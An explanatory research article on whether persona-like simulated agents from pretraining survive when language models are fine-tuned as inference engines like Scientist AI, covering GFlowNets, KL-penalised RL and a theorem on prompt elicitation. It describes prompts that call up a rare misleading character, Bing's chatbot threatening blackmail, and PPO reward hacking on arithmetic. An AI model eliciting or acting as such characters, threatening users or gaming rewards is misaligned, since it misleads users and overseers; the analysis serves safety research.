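# Simulated agents in pretrained language models fine-tuned as probabilistic inference engines

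## What is a simulated agent, and why might an inference engine contain one?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of human writing to predict how a piece of text continues. Many kinds of people produced that writing, so the model learns to continue text in many voices, such as a tax lawyer's, a teenager's or a film villain's. A *simulated character* is a speaker with recognisable traits whose text the model is producing. Researchers also call it a persona or a simulacrum. A *simulated agent* is a simulated character that pursues goals, in the sense that its words are those of someone trying to bring something about.

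An *inference engine* is a language model that proposes hypotheses or gives probabilities, but doesn't hold conversations or take actions. One plan for such a system is Scientist AI, a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safer alternative to AI agents. The near-term version of the plan fine-tunes an existing language model, meaning that developers train it further on a new task. When fine-tuning begins, the model can already simulate all the characters it learned in its earlier training. Most of what researchers know about those characters comes from models that write free text, especially chatbots, and few experiments have tested inference engines directly.

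### How predicting text teaches a model to write as many people

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For a sequence w₁ … wₙ it returns a probability for every token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Training compares those probabilities with the token that followed in the source and adjusts the network to give that token a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. A single sentence provides several predictions to train on. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) uses the example "The answer is a question", where the model must predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. This training produces a *base model*. Further training as an assistant,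 usually with reinforcement learning (which strengthens whatever behaviour receives a high score), turns it into a *post-trained model*.

The training objective makes no reference to speakers, but knowing who is writing makes the next token easier to predict. Suppose the words "The new runway will be a" appear equally often in airline press releases, where "boost" follows, and in residents' petitions, where "disaster" does. A model that can't tell the sources apart can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69. A model that recognises the source from the letterhead or the tone of the previous paragraph, and gives the right word 0.9, has a loss of about 0.11. Over trillions of tokens, that difference pushes the network towards tracking who is speaking and what they are after, since a negotiator's next sentence depends on the deal the negotiator wants. In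 *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat this as a defect of ordinary training text, because agents write with purposes, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns how they pursue goals through language as well as facts about the world.

Software generates text from a language model by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, appending it and running the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a simple way to turn this into a chatbot. The model's text alternates with a user's, and a hidden preamble before the conversation introduces an assistant and gives a sample of its dialogue. A plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would reply. On this account the assistant is a simulated character, and its brief description can have less influence as the conversation grows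 and supplies other cues. In February 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to threaten blackmail and declare love. To explain this, the paper points to stock characters in the training text, such as the rejected lover and the AI that turns on humans to protect itself.

### The simulator view

The *simulator view* holds that a base model is a general predictor of text that can produce many characters without being any of them. Its best-known statement is an essay by janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI company Conjecture, which compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student and not to the laws. The trained network corresponds to the laws, and the characters correspond to the things the laws govern. So the question "is the model an agent?" may have different answers for the network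 and for a character in its output. The same network can continue a poisoner's diary or the notes of the detective on the case, and either character disappears when the scene changes.

*Simulators* generalises this into the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own capability.

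Could the network still have one goal of its own, to predict well? An agent that valued correct prediction would have reason to make its text more predictable and to prevent its own shutdown. *Simulators* argues that pretraining scores each prediction only against a fixed text, never by the consequences of text the model generates, so training gives no advantage to a network that would steer events. This seems right about the incentives, but it applies only if the network actually performs the task it was scored on, and janus lists whether powerful predictors will do so as an open question.

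Shanahan and colleagues add that a conversation seldom contains one settled character. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object commits to it, whereas a chatbot that claims to have thought of one produces answers consistent with its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, sometimes a different object will appear that fits the earlier answers equally well. (They point out that a chatbot that first writes the object down in a private note would be committed.) Similarly, a range of characters, which they call a "superposition", fits the text so far, and each new line narrows the range.

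Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to a character. A simulated character is first a pattern in text, and only measurements inside the network could show that it is anything more. Their account also covers only base models. They say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the account, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Applying the simulator view to a fine-tuned inference engine is therefore an extrapolation. Describing a character as role-play also does not make it harmless, since a chatbot that can move money can cause real losses by role-playing a fraud.

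### Hypotheses, priors and posteriors

An inference engine weighs hypotheses, statements that would help to explain an observation if they were true. For example, a householder might want to explain why the lawn is wet at seven in the morning. Before looking at the lawn, the householder gives each possible cause a *prior* probability. Each cause also has a *likelihood*, the probability that the lawn would be wet if that cause were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products, here 0.30, so that the results add up to one. The results are the *posterior* probabilities, which are how strongly the householder should believe in each cause after seeing the lawn.

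| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a wet lawn | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained overnight | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| The sprinkler ran, without rain | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Neither (dew, perhaps) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

A *posterior sampler* is a model that produces each hypothesis with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. In a hundred draws it would give rain about sixty times, the sprinkler seventeen times and neither twenty-three times. A model that always gave the most probable answer would output "it rained" a hundred times, and its user would not learn that the alternatives together have a 40 per cent chance. Bengio and colleagues regard this loss of information as a safety problem. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a system should report the risk averaged across both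 rather than rely on whichever one it selected.

The posterior also gives probabilities for other statements. If the street outside is certain to be wet after rain and has a one-in-ten chance of being wet otherwise, the probability that it is wet now is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. This sum is easy to calculate with three hypotheses, but it is too large for any computer when it covers all the explanations a scientist might entertain, so Bengio and colleagues want a neural network to approximate the answer.

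The same arithmetic describes what a base model does with speakers. The hypotheses are now "an airline wrote this" and "a residents' group wrote this" instead of rain and the sprinkler, and each new word is evidence. The superposition of characters is then a posterior over authors, and *Simulators* describes the objective of next-token training as ideal Bayesian inference over the training text. In that sense a base model is already close to an inference engine, but it infers what somebody would write, and truth matters only so far as it affects what people write. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Ordinary training on it, without a later correction, would produce models that claim the Earth is flat.

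The characters are therefore a large part of what a pretrained model's probabilities describe. Fine-tuning the model into an inference engine means changing those probabilities so that they describe what is true rather than what people would write.

### What an inference engine puts out

One possible job for the engine is to sample hypotheses. Given the input "The lawn is wet at seven in the morning", it might return "It rained overnight" on one draw and "The sprinkler ran" on another. The other is to report the probability that a statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a post from LawZero, the research organisation developing the system, gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities for that sentence, but they measure how likely one string of tokens is to follow another.

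Scientist AI divides the two jobs between two components. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls them the *Explainer*, which proposes hypotheses, and the *Predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. (The 2025 paper has a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions.) The Predictor can respond directly or average over several statements the Explainer suggests. The Explainer's suggestions may help with a mathematical conjecture, for example. The Predictor might have little basis for an estimate on its own, but given a good proof sketch, it can evaluate the steps and give a more confident estimate.

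A hypothesis and a probability are both sparser than a chatbot's reply, so they give a character less room to express itself. A probability gives it much less room than a hypothesis, because a probability is one number, whereas a language model composes a hypothesis token by token, just as it composes a line of dialogue. Fornasiere and colleagues use this difference by letting the component that writes hypotheses produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator of probabilities evaluates them. The design therefore depends on the estimator, which starts from random weights and so has no characters to inherit. An estimator that started as a pretrained language model might inherit some.

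### The two Scientist AI plans

The 2025 paper gives a plan for each kind of starting point. Its authors did not know how soon dangerous AI agents might arrive and wanted something usable at any date, so they proposed pursuing both plans at once.

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate short explanatory hypotheses and use it as a *guardrail*, a check that stops another AI's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The model would also have to learn to translate text into probabilities over separate statements, so that it could judge whether a statement is true separately from how likely anyone is to phrase it that way. Bengio and colleagues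 concede that such guardrails would be "not perfectly reliable".

Developers would train the long-term system from scratch on the full Bayesian objective, largely with synthetic examples that its own world model generates. The authors prefer this to building on a pretrained model because it removes the risks of reinforcement learning and avoids the tendency to imitate humans. They write that a model that imitates humans could "implicitly embody human-like agency", which they want to eliminate by the time AI reaches human level. The 2026 paper makes this preference a rule for the Predictor.

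Their concern is that a prompt evokes a particular kind of person, who may not be benevolent, and that the model may infer a goal such a person would have and generate words that serve it, even though nobody mentioned the goal. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term *implicit agency* for the wider problem of goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers did not specify. It identifies pretraining on human text as the first source and reinforcement learning, which strengthens what pretraining began, as a second. Most current frontier models have been through both, so a guardrail built from one would inherit the range of characters learned in pretraining as well as an assistant character that further training has reinforced. However, the evidence for this warning comes from chatbots and AI agents, and neither document tests a fine-tuned inference engine for the same behaviour.

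One reason to start from a pretrained model is that it already exists, whereas the long-term plan depends on methods that, as of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried only on specialised theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models. A better reason is that language models may be well suited to generating hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues think so because people write constantly about causes, justifications and explanations. However, a model learns to explain a wet lawn from largely the same writing that teaches it to sound like a liar or a zealot, and it is not obvious that fine-tuning can keep the first ability and remove the second.

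The first question is whether the characters remain after fine-tuning. They might disappear, or they might persist unused until some prompt or long stretch of generated text brings them out. If they persist, it matters whether they can affect the hypotheses and probabilities the system outputs, since a character that can't affect either is of little practical concern. If a character can shift those outputs towards its goal, there is a further question of whether the system itself has that goal or is still only predicting someone who does, as the simulator view holds.

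## How is a language model turned into a posterior sampler?

A base model generates text from left to right, so it can continue a story but has no direct way to fill in a missing middle. Suppose a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". The sentence "She ate a mouse" would explain the change, and so would many others. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) treat the search for such a sentence as Bayesian inference, and fine-tune a language model to generate each possible explanation in proportion to its posterior probability. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, and Bengio and colleagues cite it when they describe the Explainer.

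### Explanations from the model's own posterior

Let x be the question or opening, y the answer or ending, and z the hidden reasoning between them. The pretrained model gives a probability p(x, z, y) to the whole text. By Bayes' rule, the posterior over the reasoning is

p(z | x, y) = p(x, z, y) / Σ p(x, z′, y),

where the sum runs over every possible line of reasoning z′.

The numerator is easy to compute by running the model once over the text and multiplying the token probabilities. The denominator is hard to compute because it sums over every possible z, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Generating z one token at a time doesn't avoid this problem. Choosing the first token correctly requires the total probability of every continuation that starts with that token and leads to y, but the model's ordinary next-token probabilities don't account for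 y, which comes later.

Hu and colleagues use *amortised inference*, in which they train a network to draw the samples directly. Most of the computation happens in advance, and each sample then takes about as much computation as ordinary text generation. One alternative is to make random changes to a candidate explanation and accept or reject each change, but useful changes are hard to design for language, and the search starts again for every new question.

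Their network is a *GFlowNet* (generative flow network), which builds an object in steps and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a positive score, the reward. The name comes from a picture of a fluid that enters at the empty sequence, divides at every choice of token, and should reach each finished sequence in an amount proportional to its reward. Here the object is z and the reward is p(x, z, y), so an explanation with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often. Because the frequencies must add up to one, they should then equal the posterior.

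The loss compares two places where the same sequence could stop. Suppose that stopping after "She ate" has a reward of 0.001, and stopping after "She ate a mouse" has a reward of 0.004. A correct sampler would produce the longer version four times as often. Suppose also that after writing "She ate", the network has a 0.2 probability of stopping there and a 0.4 probability of adding "a mouse" and then stopping. It produces the longer version only twice as often, so its ratio is wrong by a factor of two. The loss is the square of the logarithm of that factor, about 0.48, and training lowers it here by shifting probability from stopping to continuing. Hu and colleagues add up this penalty over every pair of stopping points in a sequence. They don't need to compute the impossible sum of rewards over all sequences, because it would divide both rewards equally and so cancels.

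A correct sampler has zero loss on every sequence, so the training sequences can come from any source. Hu and colleagues combine samples from the current network, samples from the same network with its randomness raised or lowered, and earlier sequences stored in a replay buffer.

The method uses two copies of the language model. One stays frozen and computes the rewards. The other starts with the same weights and is trained to become the sampler. Most of its weights also stay fixed, because Hu and colleagues use *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added parameters. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they added 80 million. The sampler is therefore the pretrained model plus an adjustment, and how much of the pretrained model's characters survives that adjustment would have to be measured.

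The sampler can take both x and y as input, as in the story, or x alone, which lets it generate reasoning for a question without a known answer. When it takes x alone, the frozen copy produces an answer from each piece of reasoning, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

### The experiments of 2023

The largest model in these experiments had six billion parameters, so most of the numbers are now dated. As a first check, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J for a random whole number and tried to make all numbers up to 100 equally likely. They measured the error with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. GFlowNet training reduced it from 3.37 to about 0.0001. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed. Every valid number earns the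 same reward, so making them equally likely does not increase the expected reward.

On 100 unseen stories with a missing sentence, GPT-4 rated the coherence of the GFlowNet's versions at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 2.4 for prompting alone and 4.3 for the original stories. In a test of whether a film review states facts or opinions, the GFlowNet scored 71.4 per cent after ten labelled examples, against 64.3 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. With fifty examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead.

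The largest gains came in arithmetic. GPT-J had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that accepts only two at a time, and the training problems contained three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked examples in the buffer | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
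| GFlowNet, no worked examples | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Hu and colleagues argue that PPO exploited a flawed reward, and that the GFlowNet avoided this by matching the whole distribution. Their own samples make this hard to accept as the full explanation. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, PPO learned to repeat the expression without using the calculator. This useless text had a log reward of −2.39 under the frozen model, while the correct working had −11.72. The difference of 9.33 makes the useless text about 11,000 times as probable as the correct working under the distribution the GFlowNet was supposed to match, so a perfect sampler would hardly ever have solved the problem. The GFlowNet probably did well because it started from good examples and had not fully matched its target distribution when training stopped, which would also explain why it did so badly without those examples.

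Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge. This is a serious limit for an inference engine, because a better sampler reproduces the model's mistakes more faithfully.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning can also train a model toward a posterior, if the objective penalizes moving away from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without this penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the single output with the highest reward. This happens even with a perfect reward and an exhaustive search, because any probability given to another output lowers the average reward.

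Developers of assistants therefore commonly maximise

J(π) = E[r(z)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, r is the reward, E is the average over samples from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log π(z) − log π₀(z) over the same samples. Substituting this and taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(z) − log( π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β) ) ].

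The product π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β) need not add up to one over all outputs. Let C be its sum, and let π\*(z) = π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β) / C, which does add up to one. The objective becomes

J(π) = β · log C − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π\*. The optimum is therefore π\*, the starting distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity.

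Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If the starting model generates reasoning z with probability p(z | x), the reward is log p(y | x, z), and β is 1, then the optimum is proportional to p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), which is the posterior that Hu and colleagues wanted to sample. The two methods train the model differently, but ideally both end at this posterior.

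The wet lawn example from the previous section shows how much this differs from maximising reward. The likelihoods are 0.90 for rain, 0.50 for the sprinkler and 0.10 for neither, and each hypothesis's reward is the logarithm of its likelihood.

| Hypothesis | Starting model | Reward maximised | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained overnight | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
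| The sprinkler ran, without rain | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Only β = 1 gives the posterior. With β = 2, the model stays too close to its starting distribution and still favours "neither". With β = 0.5, it treats one wet lawn as two independent pieces of evidence and becomes overconfident.

A penalty produces a useful inference engine only if the reward is the logarithm of a likelihood, on the right scale. When developers train an assistant, the reward usually comes from a model of which texts people prefer. The optimum is then the starting model updated on the "evidence" that people like the text, not on evidence that the text is true.

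The derivation also describes only where training should end. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward objective itself pushes the model towards a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes this push and needs careful tuning. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β can even cause collapse if the network can't represent the ideal distribution, because training then settles on a few valid outputs that the network can represent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. We therefore can't assume that an existing post-trained model samples from any particular posterior just because its developers used a KL penalty.

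### FlowRL and training at larger scale

Later researchers applied GFlowNet training to much larger models, mostly to get more varied solutions to problems. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists uses in mathematics, puzzles and the search for prompts that make models misbehave. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trained models to solve mathematics and programming problems with the loss

( log C(x) + log π(z | x) − log π₀(z | x) − β · r(x, z) )².

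Here z is the whole response to problem x, and a small extra network learns to estimate log C(x), the logarithm of the normalising sum. When the loss is zero for every response, π is again the starting model multiplied by an exponential of the reward and renormalised. The prior in this posterior comes from the language model, while the reward comes from an outside check of the answer.

In this formula β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 15. If a right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the target distribution would make a right answer e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) times as likely as a wrong one that the starting model considered equally likely. The target is therefore close to the starting model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct. That is a sensible target for solving problems, but it does not estimate how likely an uncertain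 statement is to be true.

With a 32-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 model, FlowRL averaged 48.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. PPO averaged 43.3, and GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same problem, averaged 38.3. At 7 billion parameters, FlowRL averaged 35.6, PPO 32.0 and GRPO 32.5. At the larger size, however, PPO scored higher than FlowRL on the 2024 AIME competition, and both PPO and GRPO scored higher on the 2023 AMC. When GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of the solutions, FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's.

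In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the extra network contributed almost nothing. When they replaced its estimates with random noise, average accuracy rose from 35.6 to 36.2 per cent. The network also destabilised training, with enormous gradients in 55 of 421 steps. They instead estimated log C(x) from the group of responses that training already samples for each problem. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with their method reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL at the same size, and the method remained stable in a model with 235 billion parameters.

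This is good evidence that GFlowNet-style training works on large language models, but not that the trained models are accurate posterior samplers. The benchmarks count correct answers, and a model can become more accurate and more varied without producing any two solutions at the right relative frequency. Both methods also divide log-probabilities by response length to keep training stable, which alters the target, though Liu and colleagues regard the change as mild when responses have similar lengths. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the more basic objection that FlowRL minimises a divergence averaged over the model's own samples, so a good solution the model never produces adds nothing to the measured error. In an inference engine, the missing solution might be the only hypothesis under which an action does harm.

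### Learning from a posterior computed elsewhere

In a small enough problem, an ordinary program can calculate the correct posterior, and a language model can learn from the program. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses flight booking as such a problem. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then sees which flight the user wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each of the 624 possible users has different preferences. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users and updates them by Bayes' rule after each round.

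Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to imitate the program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. For comparison, they trained other copies on an oracle's recommendations, which always matched the user's choice. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. Guessing would give 33%, and the Bayesian Assistant reached 81%.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
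|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The program is a better teacher than the oracle, even though the program is often wrong and the oracle is always right. A likely reason is that the program's guesses depend only on evidence that the language model can also see, while the oracle's first recommendation depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred.

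The skill carried over to other tasks. Training Gemma only on flight recommendations raised its accuracy from 37 to 66 per cent at recommending hotels and from 54 to 73 per cent at choosing real products in a simulated web shop. The researchers could not easily build an exact Bayesian program for the shopping task. The fine-tuned models also rated a user's preferences from 1 to 5 more accurately, a task closer to what an inference engine does than recommending a flight.

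In this experiment, a program separate from the language models computed the posterior. The models were shown which flight the program recommended, but not the posterior or the program's confidence in the recommendation. They were also conversational assistants already trained to follow instructions, so the results apply to inference engines only by analogy.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of the same models to find out whether they had learned Bayesian reasoning or only to reproduce its results. They set four requirements. The model should recommend the same flight as the program, and its internal activity should encode the program's beliefs about the user. Changing those encoded beliefs should change the recommendation to match. Finally, the model should use its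 beliefs to choose a flight by weighing how well each one would suit the user.

The Gemma model trained on the program's guesses matched the program 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the one trained on correct answers. Its mistakes were also more sensible, usually favouring the program's second choice. Simple statistical readouts recovered the program's beliefs from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the one trained on the program. When the researchers overwrote the encoded beliefs, that model's answers matched the new beliefs with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, against a near-chance 0.52 for the other model. The edit had to cover many tokens and several layers at once, so the belief doesn't seem to be stored in any single place.

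The researchers then fed each model's decoded beliefs into the program's decision rule. For the model trained on the program, agreement rose only from 84 to 86 per cent, so most of its remaining errors came from imperfect beliefs rather than poor use of them. The other model's agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent. Both models were more decisive than the program and gave too much probability to their preferred flight. Training only on top choices could easily cause this overconfidence, which would matter a great deal in a system that outputs a probability.

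A natural remedy is to include the teacher's uncertainty in the training text. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model on text from a Bayesian program that outputs its beliefs. When the task is identifying a hidden logic circuit, the text gives a probability for each entry in the circuit's table of outputs. An external program again computes the posterior, but this time the model learns to state it.

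### A posterior over text or over the world

A posterior defined by a language model exists for any question that someone can put into words, but it is only as good as the model's estimates of what text is likely. Defining the posterior independently of the model avoids this weakness, but somebody must then supply the prior and the likelihood, and exact calculation worked for the flights because there were only 624 users to consider. Open-ended questions have no such short list of hypotheses, so an engine for them would have to learn from problems with calculable answers and apply the skill elsewhere. The web shop results offer some support for this kind of transfer, but only in recommendation accuracy, because the researchers had no exact posterior to compare with there.

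The Predictor in Scientist AI has a target defined independently of any language model's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write this target as P₀(· | Dₙ), a prior over statements about the world updated on a dataset of n examples. Starting the Predictor from pretrained weights would not change the target, but it could affect how close training gets to it, particularly on questions unlike those in the dataset. In the method of Hu and colleagues, the pretrained model supplies both the starting weights and the target, so even a perfectly trained sampler would give a character's reasoning the same probability as the pretrained model's posterior does.

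## Can a prompt still call up a character after fine-tuning?

If the pretrained model defines the target distribution, as in Hu and colleagues' method, even a perfectly trained sampler keeps that model's characters. A suitable prompt can then make an otherwise rare character appear often.

### The starting model as a mixture of characters

Imagine that every text the starting model might produce comes from one of many characters, most of them as dull as an encyclopedia editor. Character i has a weight wᵢ, which is its share of the text the model writes without a prompt, and a probability Pᵢ(text) of writing any particular text. The model's own probability for a text is then

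P(text) = Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(text).

If the sampler sees a question x and an answer y, its target for the reasoning z between them is

p(z | x, y) = Σ vᵢ · Pᵢ(z | x, y), where vᵢ = wᵢ · Pᵢ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ · Pⱼ(x, y).

Fine-tuning keeps the same characters and changes only their weights, according to how likely each character was to write x and y. A character drops out only if it could never have written them, which is rare because any given kind of writer could write almost any sentence.

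The ideal target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also keeps every character. It multiplies the probability of each output by exp(reward/β), which is always above zero, so each character's weight changes in proportion to the average of that factor over the character's outputs. A low reward can make a character a thousand times rarer. A reward for correct answers does not make a character that answers correctly any rarer, whatever else that character wants.

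Suppose the engine has to estimate the probability that a company's share price will rise this month. A stock promoter, with a weight of 0.001, would answer 0.9. All the other characters would answer 0.2. The promoter is twice as likely as the others to write each sentence of the prompt, so each sentence doubles the promoter's odds, which start at 1 to 999. The last column averages the characters' answers using their new weights.

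| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the promoter | Promoter's weight | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 32 : 999 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1,024 : 999 | 0.506 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 32,768 : 999 | 0.970 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 : 999 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The answer barely changes over the first five sentences, then moves most of the way within the next ten. If fine-tuning had made the promoter a thousand times rarer, the same change would have taken about ten more sentences.

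*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same calculation, in logarithms, to model how prompts change a language model's persona. The log odds of a persona are its log prior odds plus the log of how many times more likely the prompt is under that persona than otherwise. In the example, the log odds start at −6.9 and each sentence adds 0.69.

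The example makes the promoter easier to call up than real prompts might, for two reasons. First, each sentence adds new evidence, whereas ten versions of one slogan would count for little more than one. Second, the sentences consistently favour the promoter. An ordinary query doesn't favour the promoter, because a promoter and an encyclopedia editor are about equally likely to write that the lawn is wet.

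### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this argument into a theorem. They score each sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and divide the model into a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

The theorem has three assumptions. The bad part has some weight, so α is above zero. Its average score is no higher than a negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Finally, the two parts remain distinguishable: in text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on a logarithmic scale. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Then, for any small ε, some prompt with a length of

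( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) / β sentences

brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

Wolf and colleagues find such a prompt in text from the bad part itself. On average, n sentences of it raise the log odds of P₋ by more than βn, so at least one sequence of n sentences must do so. With α = 0.001, β = 0.69 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 15 sentences. The first ten bring the bad part to even odds, as in the table, and the rest make it dominate. The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad part a million times rarer adds only about twenty sentences. Drawing a hundred responses and keeping the best-behaved one also protects little, since the prompt only has to be about seven sentences longer.

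Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a language model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to show an unwanted behaviour. To test the theorem, they prompted the original model with the copy's text. Across two behaviours, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which would make the bad part's weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20, so a single sentence would multiply the bad part's odds by at least 148. For one behaviour, these estimates predicted that the chat model would change after about three sentences, and it changed after a few.

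Their estimate of β was about a fifth as large for the base model as for the chat model. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that training on human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and so easier to elicit with a prompt. If fine-tuning an inference engine did the same, seeing few bad outputs on ordinary queries would be poor evidence that a prompt couldn't elicit them.

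### Does the theorem apply to a single probability?

The theorem is about sentences, while an engine may output only a number. One of its supporting results covers that case. It says that after any prompt, the model's average score differs from the bad part's average score by at most

2 · (1 − α)/α · P₊(prompt)/P₋(prompt).

This holds for any way of scoring the output between −1 and +1, and it doesn't require the bad part to behave badly. Suppose the output is a probability p, scored as 2p − 1. After the twenty sentences in the table, the bound is 0.002, so the engine's average reported probability is within 0.001 of the promoter's. If the engine samples exactly from a text model's posterior, a short output does not by itself prevent a prompt from calling up a character.

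The other assumptions are harder to apply to an inference engine. It is easy to imagine a character that is always rude, but a character that gives misleading probabilities would more plausibly be accurate about the weather and misleading only about the one matter it cares about. Its average score over all questions might therefore be good. In that case the theorem does not apply to the engine in general, although the bound still applies to the question on which the character misleads.

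Distinguishability is a condition on the prompt, so it depends on how much text the engine accepts. A bare statement leaves room for perhaps one telling sentence, while pages of evidence leave room for hundreds. Real training may also weaken the link between the prompt and the answer. Fine-tuning that scores only the final number could teach a network to ignore the prompt's apparent author, if the training examples include many voices and the voice never helps to predict the truth. Such a network would no longer match the text model's posterior, but it would be better than an exact sampler at preventing prompts from calling up characters.

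The mathematics does not determine whether the character called up would give a different number. If the promoter and the encyclopedia editor both said 0.2, giving the promoter all the weight would not change the output.

### Questions that make a predictor imitate another AI

A prompt can call up a character without describing one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a prompt as an observation from which a model infers what sort of world would contain that text. It treats fine-tuning as another way to impose the same kind of condition. The main risk it raises is that a user will request work so good that its most likely author is another AI.

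The paper's example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been human, but in 2022 at least one was almost certainly a computer. In terms of the mixture, suppose that AI systems wrote one text in a thousand and that an AI is 10,000 times as likely as a human to produce the work requested. The request then raises the odds that the author is an AI to about ten to one, the same shift that thirteen of the promoter's sentences would produce.

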